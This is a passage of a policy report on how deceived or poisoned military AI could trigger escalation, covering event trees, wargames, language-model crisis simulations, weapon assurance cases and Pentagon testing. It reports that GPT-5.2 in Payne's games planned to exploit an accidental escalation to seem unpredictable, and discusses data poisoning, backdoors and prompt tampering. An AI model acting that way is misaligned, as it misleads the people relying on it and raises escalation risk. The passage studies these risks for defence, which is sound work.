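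The greatest risk probably comes from systems that act before a person has checked their outputs, such as the Army's planned network agents. If a false alarm makes an agent cut a connection that an opponent also uses, the opponent's software may treat this as an attack and retaliate.

Soviet leaders feared that a US strike could kill them before they ordered a nuclear response, so the Soviet Union partly automated that response with a system called Perimeter. It could send launch orders under certain conditions, including nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, though a few officers in a bunker still had a role. Perimeter might have reduced the pressure on leaders to launch early, but it would have made false sensor readings extremely dangerous.

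### A third party that provokes both sides

The attacker may be a third party that manipulates one state into acting against another, which is called catalytic escalation. Johnson describes several versions in the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*.

In one scenario, a third party floods social media and open mapping platforms with false satellite images of a country's nuclear launchers on the move. The country's rival can't tell whether the images are real, but its military demands a response, and the rival strikes first. In another scenario, the third party feeds a fake video of generals planning an attack into an AI-supported intelligence system. An attacker might also deceive both states at once, so that each blames the other.

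A cruder deception fooled Pakistan's defence minister in 2016. After a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack, he replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was false, and nothing further happened. A false story can provoke a minister to post a threat, but that is very far from provoking a missile launch.

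The third party also takes a large risk, because it has to predict how two governments will behave and remain undetected when both have strong reasons to look for it. Johnson acknowledges that no catalytic nuclear war has ever occurred, and that directly attacking nuclear warning systems is probably beyond less capable groups. The deception may also fail if the two governments talk privately or if analysts recognise the fake. Planting false text for an intelligence tool to read requires much less skill than attacking a warning system, so a third party might try that first.

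### An event tree with invented numbers

Engineers use event trees to estimate how often a series of failures will lead to an accident. They assign each step a probability, given that all the earlier steps have happened, and multiply these probabilities. The probabilities below are invented and apply to one system in one crisis.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| A serious flaw remains after testing | 0.3 |
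| An opponent exploits it in the crisis | 0.2 |
| The false output gets past the operator | 0.25 |
| It leads to an act that the other side sees | 0.5 |
| The other side retaliates | 0.2 |

The product is 0.0015, or about one in 670. If an army has 50 such systems and they fail independently, the chance of at least one retaliation is 1 − (1 − 0.0015)^50, or about 7%.

Halving any one of the five probabilities halves the product for a single system, so better testing, stronger network security and better-trained operators can be equally valuable, and an official can choose whichever is cheapest. An attacker can also raise several probabilities at once by striking when everyone is tired and suspicious. If the last three rise to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, the product becomes 0.0096, and the probability for 50 systems rises from 7% to 38%.

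The 50 systems may not be independent, because armed forces often use the same model in many places. If they all use the same model, either all 50 have the flaw or none do. One attack might also reach all of them, for instance through a shared data feed. The next table compares these cases using the original probabilities.

| How the 50 systems are connected | Chance of at least one retaliation | Chance of five or more visible false acts |
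|---|---|---|
| Independent flaws and attacks | 7.2% | 0.004% |
| One shared flaw, separate attacks | 6.7% | 0.24% |
| One shared flaw, one attack on all 50 | 4.3% | 4.6% |

Sharing a model slightly lowers the chance of at least one retaliation, because in 70% of cases none of the systems has the flaw. But when failures happen, they tend to happen together. With a shared flaw and a single attack, five or more visible false acts are over 1,000 times as likely as with independent systems. An opponent may ask for an explanation after one mistaken strike, but six in one morning would look like the start of an offensive. The table applies a 0.2 chance of retaliation to each act separately, which would probably be too low in that case.

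Nobody has good data for most of these probabilities. Red teams and tests with real operators can help estimate the first three, while wargames and past crises offer some evidence about the last two. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, which is a reason to keep the last probability low. But the tree covers only deliberate attacks, and the 1979 alarm and the 2003 shootdowns both happened without one.

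Using different models in different systems would make simultaneous failures less likely, but attacks can transfer between models, so buying from two suppliers doesn't guarantee that the systems will fail independently.

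## How likely escalation is: evidence from wargames and past crises

The last three steps of the event tree are human decisions: operators accept a false output, their commanders act on it, and another government retaliates. Researchers have studied these decisions through surveys, past crises and wargames, in which people or computer programs play out an imaginary conflict under fixed rules. People have mostly shown restraint, more than some theories of escalation predict. But hardly any of this evidence involves an opponent who has deceived a machine.

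### Soldiers who distrust a targeting aid

Earlier experiments found that people often accept a computer's mistakes, but soldiers who choose targets may be more suspicious. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reproduces the abstract of a study called *Black Box Warfare*. The researchers built a close replica of a real AI targeting aid and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice too readily. The aversion was especially strong when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

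If soldiers behave this way in war, they are most likely to question a false target when a strike would kill bystanders. Such strikes are also among the most likely to provoke retaliation. Soldiers may be less careful when the model has labelled an empty truck on an open road as a missile launcher.

Explanations made participants less averse to the AI's advice. Designers add explanations so that people will use good advice, but a plausible explanation might also help a corrupted system persuade its users.

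Training may help operators to tell the difference. Researchers compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 similar members of the public and concluded that cadets can learn to be more sceptical of AI's output while remaining optimistic about its potential, according to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). Neither study was about an opponent who designs false outputs to be believed, so the event tree's 25% chance that such an output gets past the operator is still a guess.

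### A wargame about hacked nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams to test whether doubts about one's own systems create "use it or lose it" pressure. Most players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour.

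The organisers randomly gave each team one of four briefings. Some teams had a cyberattack that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. Some learned that the neighbour had such an attack against them. Others were in both situations, and the rest were in neither. The teams then planned their responses to two stages of a crisis. In the first, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and considered being the first to use nuclear weapons.

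| Team's situation | Nuclear alert in first stage | Cyberattack on nuclear command in second stage | Nuclear use in second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the cyberattack and is vulnerable to one | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Has the cyberattack only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Is vulnerable only | 28% | Not available | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Not available | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first stage, and only teams with the cyberattack used them in the second. Vulnerability on its own made players more cautious. In the vulnerable-only group, about 60% said in the first stage that it led to nuclear restraint, and 48% said so in the second. Some doubted that their own weapons would work.

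The teams' confidence in their own cyberattack was more dangerous. In the second stage, 43 teams described plans to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of these plans included a cyberattack on its nuclear command. Just over 30% of the teams without the cyberattack wrote one into their plans anyway. The two briefings described the attack and the vulnerability as almost equally uncertain, but players tended to trust the attack and play down the vulnerability.

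Vulnerability did lead some teams to try to protect their ability to retaliate by letting junior commanders launch nuclear weapons, or by automating the launch. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate after any successful attack on the command system. Under that order, commanders who mistook a malfunction for a cyberattack could have started a nuclear war.

These results count against the idea that a known weakness quickly leads to a first strike, but they don't rule it out. If the organisers divided the teams evenly, each group had about 29 teams. By the 3/n rule, no nuclear use in 29 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The teams also faced no live opponent, so the game couldn't measure retaliation.

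More importantly for AI, the vulnerability threatened the teams' ability to launch, but their information about the neighbour was accurate. A government with corrupted information about its opponent may not know that it has a reason to be cautious.

### Automated forces and a rival's AI

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the research organisation RAND, describes a wargame in which both AI and human decisions affected a conflict. Players changed how much freedom their autonomous systems had, partly to show resolve. The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding opponents' signals, especially those meant to de-escalate.

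This is the most direct wargame evidence that automated forces can set off an escalation spiral, but it comes from a single game, in a report RAND calls exploratory. One game can show that a spiral is possible, but not how often it would happen.

By contrast, CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* found that how much players knew about a rival great power's adoption of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. It reports on randomised crisis simulations held in early 2023, with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. The finding is some evidence against Johnson's argument that beliefs about an opponent's AI could drive escalation, though experienced officials may take such capabilities more seriously after three more years of rapid progress.

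Governments may want to automate nuclear decisions to make their threats more credible. In the survey experiment *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), respondents read about a Russian threat to use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked. In one version Vladimir Putin would make the final decision, and in the other a computer would. The findings suggest that automation may make a threat more credible because the leader has less control over it. A government that automates for this reason also gives up the chance to question a false warning.

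### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have also tested how language models behave when they run imaginary countries. The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each run, eight countries interacted for 14 simulated days. The same model played every country and chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times from each of three starting points.

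Each action had a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack. From a neutral start, GPT-3.5's average daily score per country rose from about 10 to 26, and about 0.2% of its actions were nuclear. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons from any starting point, while a version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7% of its actions. Starting with a cyberattack instead of a neutral situation raised the average score for two of the four safety-trained models and lowered it for the other two.

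Rivera and colleagues called their study a proof of concept and warned that the wording of their prompts probably affected the results. All five models they tested are now obsolete.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, showed how much simple changes can matter. They ran each version ten times, using the neutral scenario and a small model, Mistral-7B.

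| Change to the model or prompt | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| About 50 words of advice on escalation | Less than 1 point lower | 8% |
| Ask the model to balance aims against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Make its choice of words much less random | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask it to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

The unmodified model averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per country per game, or about six across all ten games. It took none when given the de-escalation prompt. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

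Elbaum and Panter's results don't support such a broad conclusion. They tested one small model and didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored well. The prompt's large effect also suggests a security problem. If adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 can cut escalation by more than half, an opponent might be able to increase it by injecting a few words, though the study didn't test this.

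### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of nuclear powers, each facing another model or a copy of itself. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against military targets in a limited area. All-out nuclear war happened three times. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession but never chose any of them.

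Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A tester who ran only games without a deadline would have thought the model fairly restrained.

The 95% figure depends heavily on the game's rules. In each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they were told that defeat would destroy their country and that "all options must be considered". A model that tries to win under these rules has good reason to escalate, so the figure is a poor guide to how often it would advise a real government to use nuclear weapons.

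Payne's rule for accidents is more relevant to manipulated systems. Whenever a model chose a nuclear threat or attack, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with something more extreme. Only the side responsible knew this was an accident, so the other side saw the act without an explanation, as a foreign government might after a corrupted map led to a strike.

Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. They caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks. It had chosen a final warning in one case and a campaign of limited strikes in the other. Models could have told their opponents about an accident, but some planned to exploit it. GPT-5.2 wrote that one of its accidents might make the opponent think it was willing to escalate unpredictably. Payne chose the accident rates, so the games don't show how common such errors would be in reality.

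Other simulations have produced milder results. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes models that usually kept nuclear use limited. The most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining. Whether models are prompted in English or another language may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran every game in English, and investigates whether other languages can strengthen restraint.

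Comparisons between language models and people are rarer. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, and the scenario's framing strongly affected the models' behaviour. This gives commanders a reason to be wary of a model's advice, but it doesn't show that they would follow it.

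None of the studies by Rivera, by Elbaum and Panter, or by Payne included an attacker who manipulated the models or their inputs, or a human commander who decided whether to follow the models, though both matter here. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) responds to the alarming headlines about such experiments. A game between two models mostly provides evidence about models, and we shouldn't use it to estimate how often human leaders would go to war.

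### Restraint after cyberattacks and lost drones

States have carried out cyber operations against one another for decades, but they have seldom led to armed retaliation. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer review case studies, experiments and wargames that found little or no evidence that cyber operations increase violence in a crisis. For example, Iran did not respond with military force after Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at its Natanz nuclear site. In May 2019 Israel did bomb a building that it said Hamas hackers were using, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

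Public opinion may be one reason for this restraint. In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans about attacks that had similar effects but were carried out by different means. People were less willing to support armed retaliation for a cyberattack than for other attacks, even when they thought the damage was comparable.

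Leaders may not behave like survey respondents, though, and the method can affect the result. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compares a survey experiment with a wargame on a different question, whether nuclear weapons designed for limited use make escalation more likely. The survey suggested that they do, but the effect was smaller in the wargame.

States have also shown restraint after losing drones. When Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump prepared retaliatory strikes but said he called them off ten minutes beforehand because killing about 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of a US drone over the Black Sea, and its operators had to bring it down in the water. The United States protested but did not retaliate with force.

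Erik Lin-Greenberg found a similar pattern in experimental wargames, where players escalated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. RAND's finding that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones fits this pattern, because an attack on a crewed system puts lives at risk.

### Why a deceived AI system might be different

The cyber record mainly shows how governments respond when somebody attacks their computers. In the example of the poisoned launcher model, a government attacks trucks or bases because its computer is wrong, and the other government is responding to a missile strike. The public's tolerance of cyberattacks may do little to calm the government that was hit. The drone cases aren't a close match either, because nobody died in them, while a strike on supposed launchers could kill their crews.

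One closer case also ended without a wider war. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. Iran did not openly retaliate with military force. But it was exhausted after nearly eight years of war with Iraq and accepted a ceasefire that month. A stronger country that expected a larger attack might have retaliated.

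Leaders in the drone crises also had time to change their minds. Trump could not have used his ten minutes to call off the strikes if software had already launched them. RAND's wargame gives some reason to expect escalation when systems act at machine speed. Past cyber operations provide little evidence about that risk, because people usually had time to investigate before their governments responded.

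Few of these cases involved deceiving the systems that warn of an attack. Stuxnet was partly similar, because it replayed normal readings to hide the damage from the plant's operators. They had to find out why centrifuges were failing, but they did not see a false warning of incoming missiles.

Schneider (2026) argues that the effect of a cyberattack on nuclear stability depends on how a country has built its networks. Relying on a few central command nodes makes a network efficient, but gives an opponent a tempting target and could encourage deliberate escalation. Complex links between nuclear and conventional systems make inadvertent escalation and accidental nuclear use more likely. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber operations and nuclear weapons* warns that attacks on nuclear command could cause organisations to break down and leave decision-makers confused. We can't learn much about either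 danger from the record of ordinary spying and sabotage.

### The part luck may have played

Past false warnings may have ended well partly through luck. In 1983, when Petrov's warning system falsely reported five US missiles, a siren sounded and a red screen flashed "launch". *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) points out that such alerts can make automation bias worse. Payne suggests that the historical record may also suffer from survivorship bias, because every nuclear crisis between great powers that we can study ended without nuclear use.

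The calculation for clean test runs also shows that a short record of false warnings without a launch proves little. With five serious false warnings and no launch, the chance of a launch each time could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The true chance was probably far lower, because officers could check other sensors. But that judgement depends on knowing how the warning systems worked, since five good outcomes alone would not justify it.

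If a researcher instead had 300 independent cyber operations with no armed response, the upper limit on the chance of such a response would be about 1%. That would be strong evidence about similar operations, but it wouldn't set a limit for an attack that makes a recognition model falsely detect missile launchers during a crisis, because the sample might not include any such attack.

It is also possible to read too much into these gaps. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees much hype in claims that military AI will transform deterrence. The known cases point towards restraint, and those who expect deceived AI to be an exception have yet to show that it would be.

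### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have corrupted an AI adviser's inputs during an international crisis game and measured how human commanders responded. Researchers have studied automation bias, prompt injection and crisis decisions, but in separate experiments.

European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental wargames on how AI influences people who make hard decisions. A suitable experiment would have two teams of experienced officers play opposing governments in real time. Each team would use an AI system that summarises reports and marks military movements on a map. The organisers would randomly assign one team's system to one of four conditions:

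1. Its inputs are accurate.
2. Its inputs contain random faults.
3. A red team alters its inputs so that the opponent's launchers seem to be leaving their bases.
4. Its inputs are accurate, but a human analyst gives the team the same false report about launchers.

The opposing team would see only what the first team does. Observers would record whether the first team believes the false report, whether it moves forces or strikes, and whether the opposing team retaliates. These outcomes correspond to the last three probabilities in the event tree. Players shouldn't know beforehand which condition they are in, since a warning would make them unusually suspicious. The organisers would explain the deception afterwards.

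Comparing the first and third conditions would show how much the attack matters. The second condition would show whether chosen errors are worse than random ones, and the fourth would show whether people react differently when a false report comes from AI. The organisers could also vary the time limit and give some teams a separate sensor. If attacks caused threatening moves only in teams without the separate sensor, armed forces would have a good idea of what to protect first.

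The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 10% of teams with accurate information make a threatening move, and the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25% at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about

7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.15² ≈ 97

games in each condition, or nearly 400 in all. With five players on each side, that is about 3,900 people, compared with 580 in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, which took two years. Testing only the first and third conditions would halve the number.

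AI players could make the experiment cheaper. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, proposes repeated, controlled wargames with calibrated AI players. But if a model played the opposing government, the experiment would no longer measure whether people retaliate. Even with human players on both sides, retaliation would be the hardest step to measure. If a quarter of the 97 teams with altered inputs made a threatening move, only about 24 opposing teams would have anything to retaliate against. If none of those teams retaliated, the true rate of retaliation could still be as high as 12%.

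## Deciding whether a system is fit to field

Officials have to approve or reject systems before anyone has measured how often deceiving one would lead to retaliation. They work from test results, a red team's report, perhaps a proof, the supplier's records and an estimate of what a failure could set off. Averaging these would be meaningless, because a good test score doesn't make up for a backdoor. An assurance case instead combines them into an argument that sets out a claim about the system, the evidence for each part of the claim and the doubts that remain. A reviewer then looks for flaws in the argument.

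### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains the main US rules for weapons that can choose their own targets. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human help once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected.

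Both types must go through realistic developmental and operational testing, however the Pentagon buys them. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The definition of failure includes the effects of decoys, false signals, cyberattacks and supply-chain infiltration, so a test report that gives only accuracy under ordinary conditions does not meet the requirement.

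The directive ties "sufficient" to the possible consequences of an unintended attack or of outsiders interfering with the weapon, without setting a numerical threshold. Fielding a gun that shoots down drones over open sea should require less evidence than fielding a drone that hunts missile launchers near a city. The directive also allows some risk, because a weapon that never fired, and so never hit the wrong target, would be useless.

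Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. For fielding, these are the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must verify, among other things, that:

- testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, to a standard that fits the consequences of failure;
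- engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour;
- its owners monitor changes in surroundings, data and use that could cause failures;
- operators understand its limits and have clear procedures for switching it off;
- lawyers have reviewed it.

A later version needs new approval if its algorithms, its targets or the countermeasures it is likely to face differ substantially from those for the version the officials approved. The deputy secretary can waive the whole review if there is an urgent military need.

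Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, and so are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles. Because the exemption depends on how the owner intends to use the weapon, a drone that is able to attack by itself can avoid the review if its owner intends to have an operator select every target.

The directive leaves out unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities and anything that isn't a weapon system. It therefore doesn't cover the Army's planned network agents. It probably doesn't cover a recognition model that only marks launchers on a commander's map either, although a false mark could start the escalation described in earlier chapters. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, which would close the most important of these gaps.

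### An assurance case for an invented drone

Suppose a company offers the Army a small armed drone that searches for missile launchers. Normally it shows each detection to an operator, who decides whether to attack. If jamming cuts the link, the drone selects and attacks launchers by itself, so it needs the senior review.

The company claims that when the drone operates alone in one border region from April to October, it will attack something other than a launcher on no more than one flight in 500. It says this holds even against an opponent who uses paint, covers and decoys but can't enter the drone's network. This is a good claim to review because it specifies the place, season, failure rate and attacker. The table gives the company's argument, with invented figures.

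| Part of the argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The drone rarely mistakes other objects for launchers | No wrong attack in 300 live and 1,200 simulated flights | The simulator may be easier than the real landscape |
| It withstands deception | A red team made it attack an empty truck on 6 of 40 flights. After retraining, the same attack failed on all 40 | Nobody tried a new attack |
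| It stays in the area that the commander sets | A proof covers the small network that steers it | The proof assumes the drone knows its position |
| It has no backdoor | The model file is signed, and the company knows the source of 94% of its 200,000 training pictures | The other 12,000 pictures could come from anyone |
| People catch its mistakes | Operators rejected 48 of 60 false detections | No operator is involved when the link is down |
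| A mistake would not widen the war | Planners expect only conventional missiles in the region | Some of the opponent's launchers can also carry nuclear missiles |

### Where the case fails

Every row of the case contains evidence, but the evidence comes from two versions of the model. The company flew its 1,500 flights before the red team arrived, then retrained the model to fix what the team had found. The flights tested the old model and the final 40 attacks tested the new one, so nobody has evidence of both kinds for either version. A reviewer would probably begin by asking which version each piece of evidence is about.

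The flight evidence is also weakened by the fact that four-fifths of the flights took place in a simulator. By the 3/n rule, 1,500 flights without a wrong attack give an upper limit of 0.2%, the one in 500 that the company claims. The 300 live flights alone give an upper limit of 1%, five times the claimed rate. The company can count the simulated flights only if it shows that the simulator produces the same mistakes as real flying, and a simulator without mud, smoke or unfamiliar trucks may not.

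The operators' good results are irrelevant to the drone's independent mode. The company's steering proof may not hold in this mode either, where it is needed most, because it assumes that the drone has an accurate position. The drone switches to this mode when someone is jamming its radio link, and an enemy who does that may well interfere with satellite navigation too.

The 12,000 pictures of unknown origin are harder to judge. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, but nobody knows whether a similar number would work on this drone. The company could remove the 12,000 pictures and retrain, but it would lose 6% of the data and need new flights.

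The last row could determine whether the drone is fit to field. If the drone destroyed a nuclear launcher by mistake, the opponent might think its nuclear forces were under attack. A failure rate that is acceptable for a drone hunting supply trucks could be far too high where such a mistake is possible.

### Turning the evidence into a decision

Suppose the company repeats all 1,500 flights with the new model, again without a wrong attack, and shows that the simulator is realistic. The reviewer can then combine the test results with the red team's results. The limit for ordinary flights is 0.2%. For flights on which the enemy tries the known deception, 40 failed attempts give a limit of about 7%. If the enemy tries it on one flight in ten, the overall limit is

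0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 7% ≈ 0.9%

That is more than four times what the company claims, and about four-fifths of it comes from deception, so additional ordinary flights would barely change the result. The sum could be too high because it adds two upper limits, but it could also be too low because the 7% covers only an attack that the model was trained against.

Bringing the limit for deception down to 0.2% would take about 1,500 failed attacks, which no programme is likely to pay for. Restricting how the Army uses the drone is cheaper. With the independent mode switched off, an operator sees every detection. If operators miss one false detection in five, as in the company's test, the overall limit falls from 0.9% to about 0.18%, just below the claimed rate. But the test had only 60 trials, so the operators' true miss rate could be as high as 30%, which would put the overall limit back above the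 claimed rate. Operators may also miss more false detections when decoys cause them, because a decoy that fools the model may also fool people.

A sensible reviewer might therefore approve the drone only with this version of the model, and only for supervised use away from bases that hold nuclear missiles. The approval could expire after six months unless a red team has tried new attacks by then. The Army would get most of what it wanted, but not a drone that keeps fighting when jammed, and that ability may have been the reason for buying it.

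### The test office after the 2025 cuts

The company in this example wrote its own assurance case, so somebody independent has to check it. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, does this for the weapon programmes on its oversight list. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to reorganise and cut most of its civilian staff. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed weapons delivery, and he estimated the savings at $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*.

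GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, examines the results. The table combines its findings with figures from Military Times and Breaking Defense.

| | Before the cuts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126, of which 106 were filled | 30, rising to 45 by September 2025 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |
| Programmes per authorised post | 2.1 | 3.8, with 45 posts |

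Having fewer people doesn't fully explain the shorter list, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee others. But the list had stayed between 237 and 266 programmes for the previous four years, so a fall of 92 in one year is unusual.

Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, sometimes in fields they didn't know. They particularly lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which a reviewer of the invented drone would need. For about two months they also had trouble getting test data, because the Pentagon had stopped work under its contract with the institute that stores it. The reorganisation abolished a directorate for emerging technologies, Military Times reported, but created new cyber and space units and staffed them faster than most of the office. The cyber unit could help with AI security.

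Coverage is thinnest for fast-track programmes, which skip some of the usual purchasing steps. In February 2026 the office's list included 15 of about 110 such programmes. Some staff worried that the armed services might choose the fast track to avoid tests that the law requires for other programmes. This weakness partly predates the cuts. In fiscal 2024 DOT&E reviewed test strategies for only 45 of 97 fast-track programmes and judged eight of the strategies inappropriate, mostly because they lacked the resources for realistic tests. The other 52 programmes hadn't finished their strategies or hadn't made them available.

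GAO concluded that the cuts raise the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. It did not identify a fielded weapon with a problem the office had missed, but such a case might be hard to find because the people who would have documented the problem have left.

Outsiders also have less information now. Members of both armed services committees wrote to Hegseth in August that all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026).

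### How often the tests were good enough

Even at full strength, the office often found that the armed services had tested too little. These are the results in its report for fiscal 2024, the last full year before the cuts.

| Judgement by the test office | Fiscal 2016–2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing adequate | 167 of 252 (66%) | 18 of 28 (64%) |
| Testing partly adequate | 61 of 252 (24%) | 4 of 28 (14%) |
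| Testing not adequate | 24 of 252 (10%) | 6 of 28 (21%) |
| System survivable | 37 of 121 (31%) | 3 of 11 (27%) |

The share of inadequate tests doubled, but 28 tests is a small sample. If the true rate had stayed at about 10%, six or more tests would be inadequate by chance in roughly one year in 20.

DOT&E gives four main reasons for the shortfalls. Some services fielded a system early with too little operational testing or none, ended tests early, collected too little data, or didn't test against every relevant threat, including cyberattack. Systems that the office did not consider fully survivable had mostly failed because of cyber vulnerabilities.

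These figures cover all kinds of weapon, and few of the systems would have depended on machine learning. Restoring the office's old staffing level probably wouldn't be enough, since about a third of tests fell short when it had more than 100 people. For AI weapons, testers are also still working out what an adequate test would be. The office's manual, for example, leaves out generative AI.

### The 2026 strategy and the president's memorandum

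The Pentagon was speeding up its adoption of AI while the test office was shrinking. Its January 2026 strategy set the 30-day deadline for new frontier models and created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that aren't set by law, as Kane and Chaudhry describe. The board therefore can't waive the security framework that Congress ordered for 2026, but it may be able to waive the test rules in Directive 3000.09, which is Pentagon policy. No public account suggests that it has done so.

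Thirty days is enough for some kinds of test. A team that keeps an isolated copy of an intelligence tool, with planted reports ready, could rerun its trials on a new model within a week or so. But it would struggle to design new attacks on that model, test them on working officers and fix the problems it found within the thirty days.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which covers AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It directs them to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and to remove unnecessary barriers. It also makes assurance one of its four main policies, and requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness to include performance outside the conditions a system was developed for, a standard that ordinary tests cannot show a system meets. The Council on Foreign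 Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* takes the standard to mean that a system is secure, tested before deployment, monitored in use and easy to cut off when it goes wrong.

Kane and Chaudhry criticise the memorandum for putting no office in charge of assurance, providing no money and requiring deployment within a month. They are right about the money, since an AI test range, for instance, depends on future funding. But the public text does assign the work, giving the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days, until 3 October, to write an assurance strategy and standard test methods. It also contains no 30-day deadline, so they may have been thinking of the January strategy.

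The memorandum also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth with concerns about any rapid rewrite (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. The update was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for clearer definitions instead of a full rewrite. No new version appears to be public as of early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is the best available guide to the rules. The Pentagon may be late, or may have changed the rules without publishing them.

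### The case for fielding sooner

In November 2025 Hegseth promised to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (Military Times). On this view, the Pentagon should accept more failed purchases so that troops spend less time fighting with outdated equipment. If a weapon spends two years in testing, the enemy it was tested against has changed by the time it is fielded, and soldiers have used something worse in the meantime.

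This argument is easiest to accept for defence against drones. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, Vincent (2026) reports that a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force called the threat fast-moving and refused to tolerate a slow bureaucracy. The Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced in September reflects similar reasoning. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the command is meant to make up for a purchasing system that can't keep pace with technology.

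Supporters can also argue that the military learns things from use in the field that it can't learn from tests, because a red team has to guess what a real enemy will try. The test office, DOT&E, has moved some way towards this position. In its report for fiscal 2025, it proposed to draw on data from the first versions that troops use, build diagnostic tools into software, and greatly reduce the separation between the developer's tests, developmental tests and operational tests. Kane and Chaudhry, who want much more evaluation, also consider the removal of many old barriers long overdue.

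### The case for testing first

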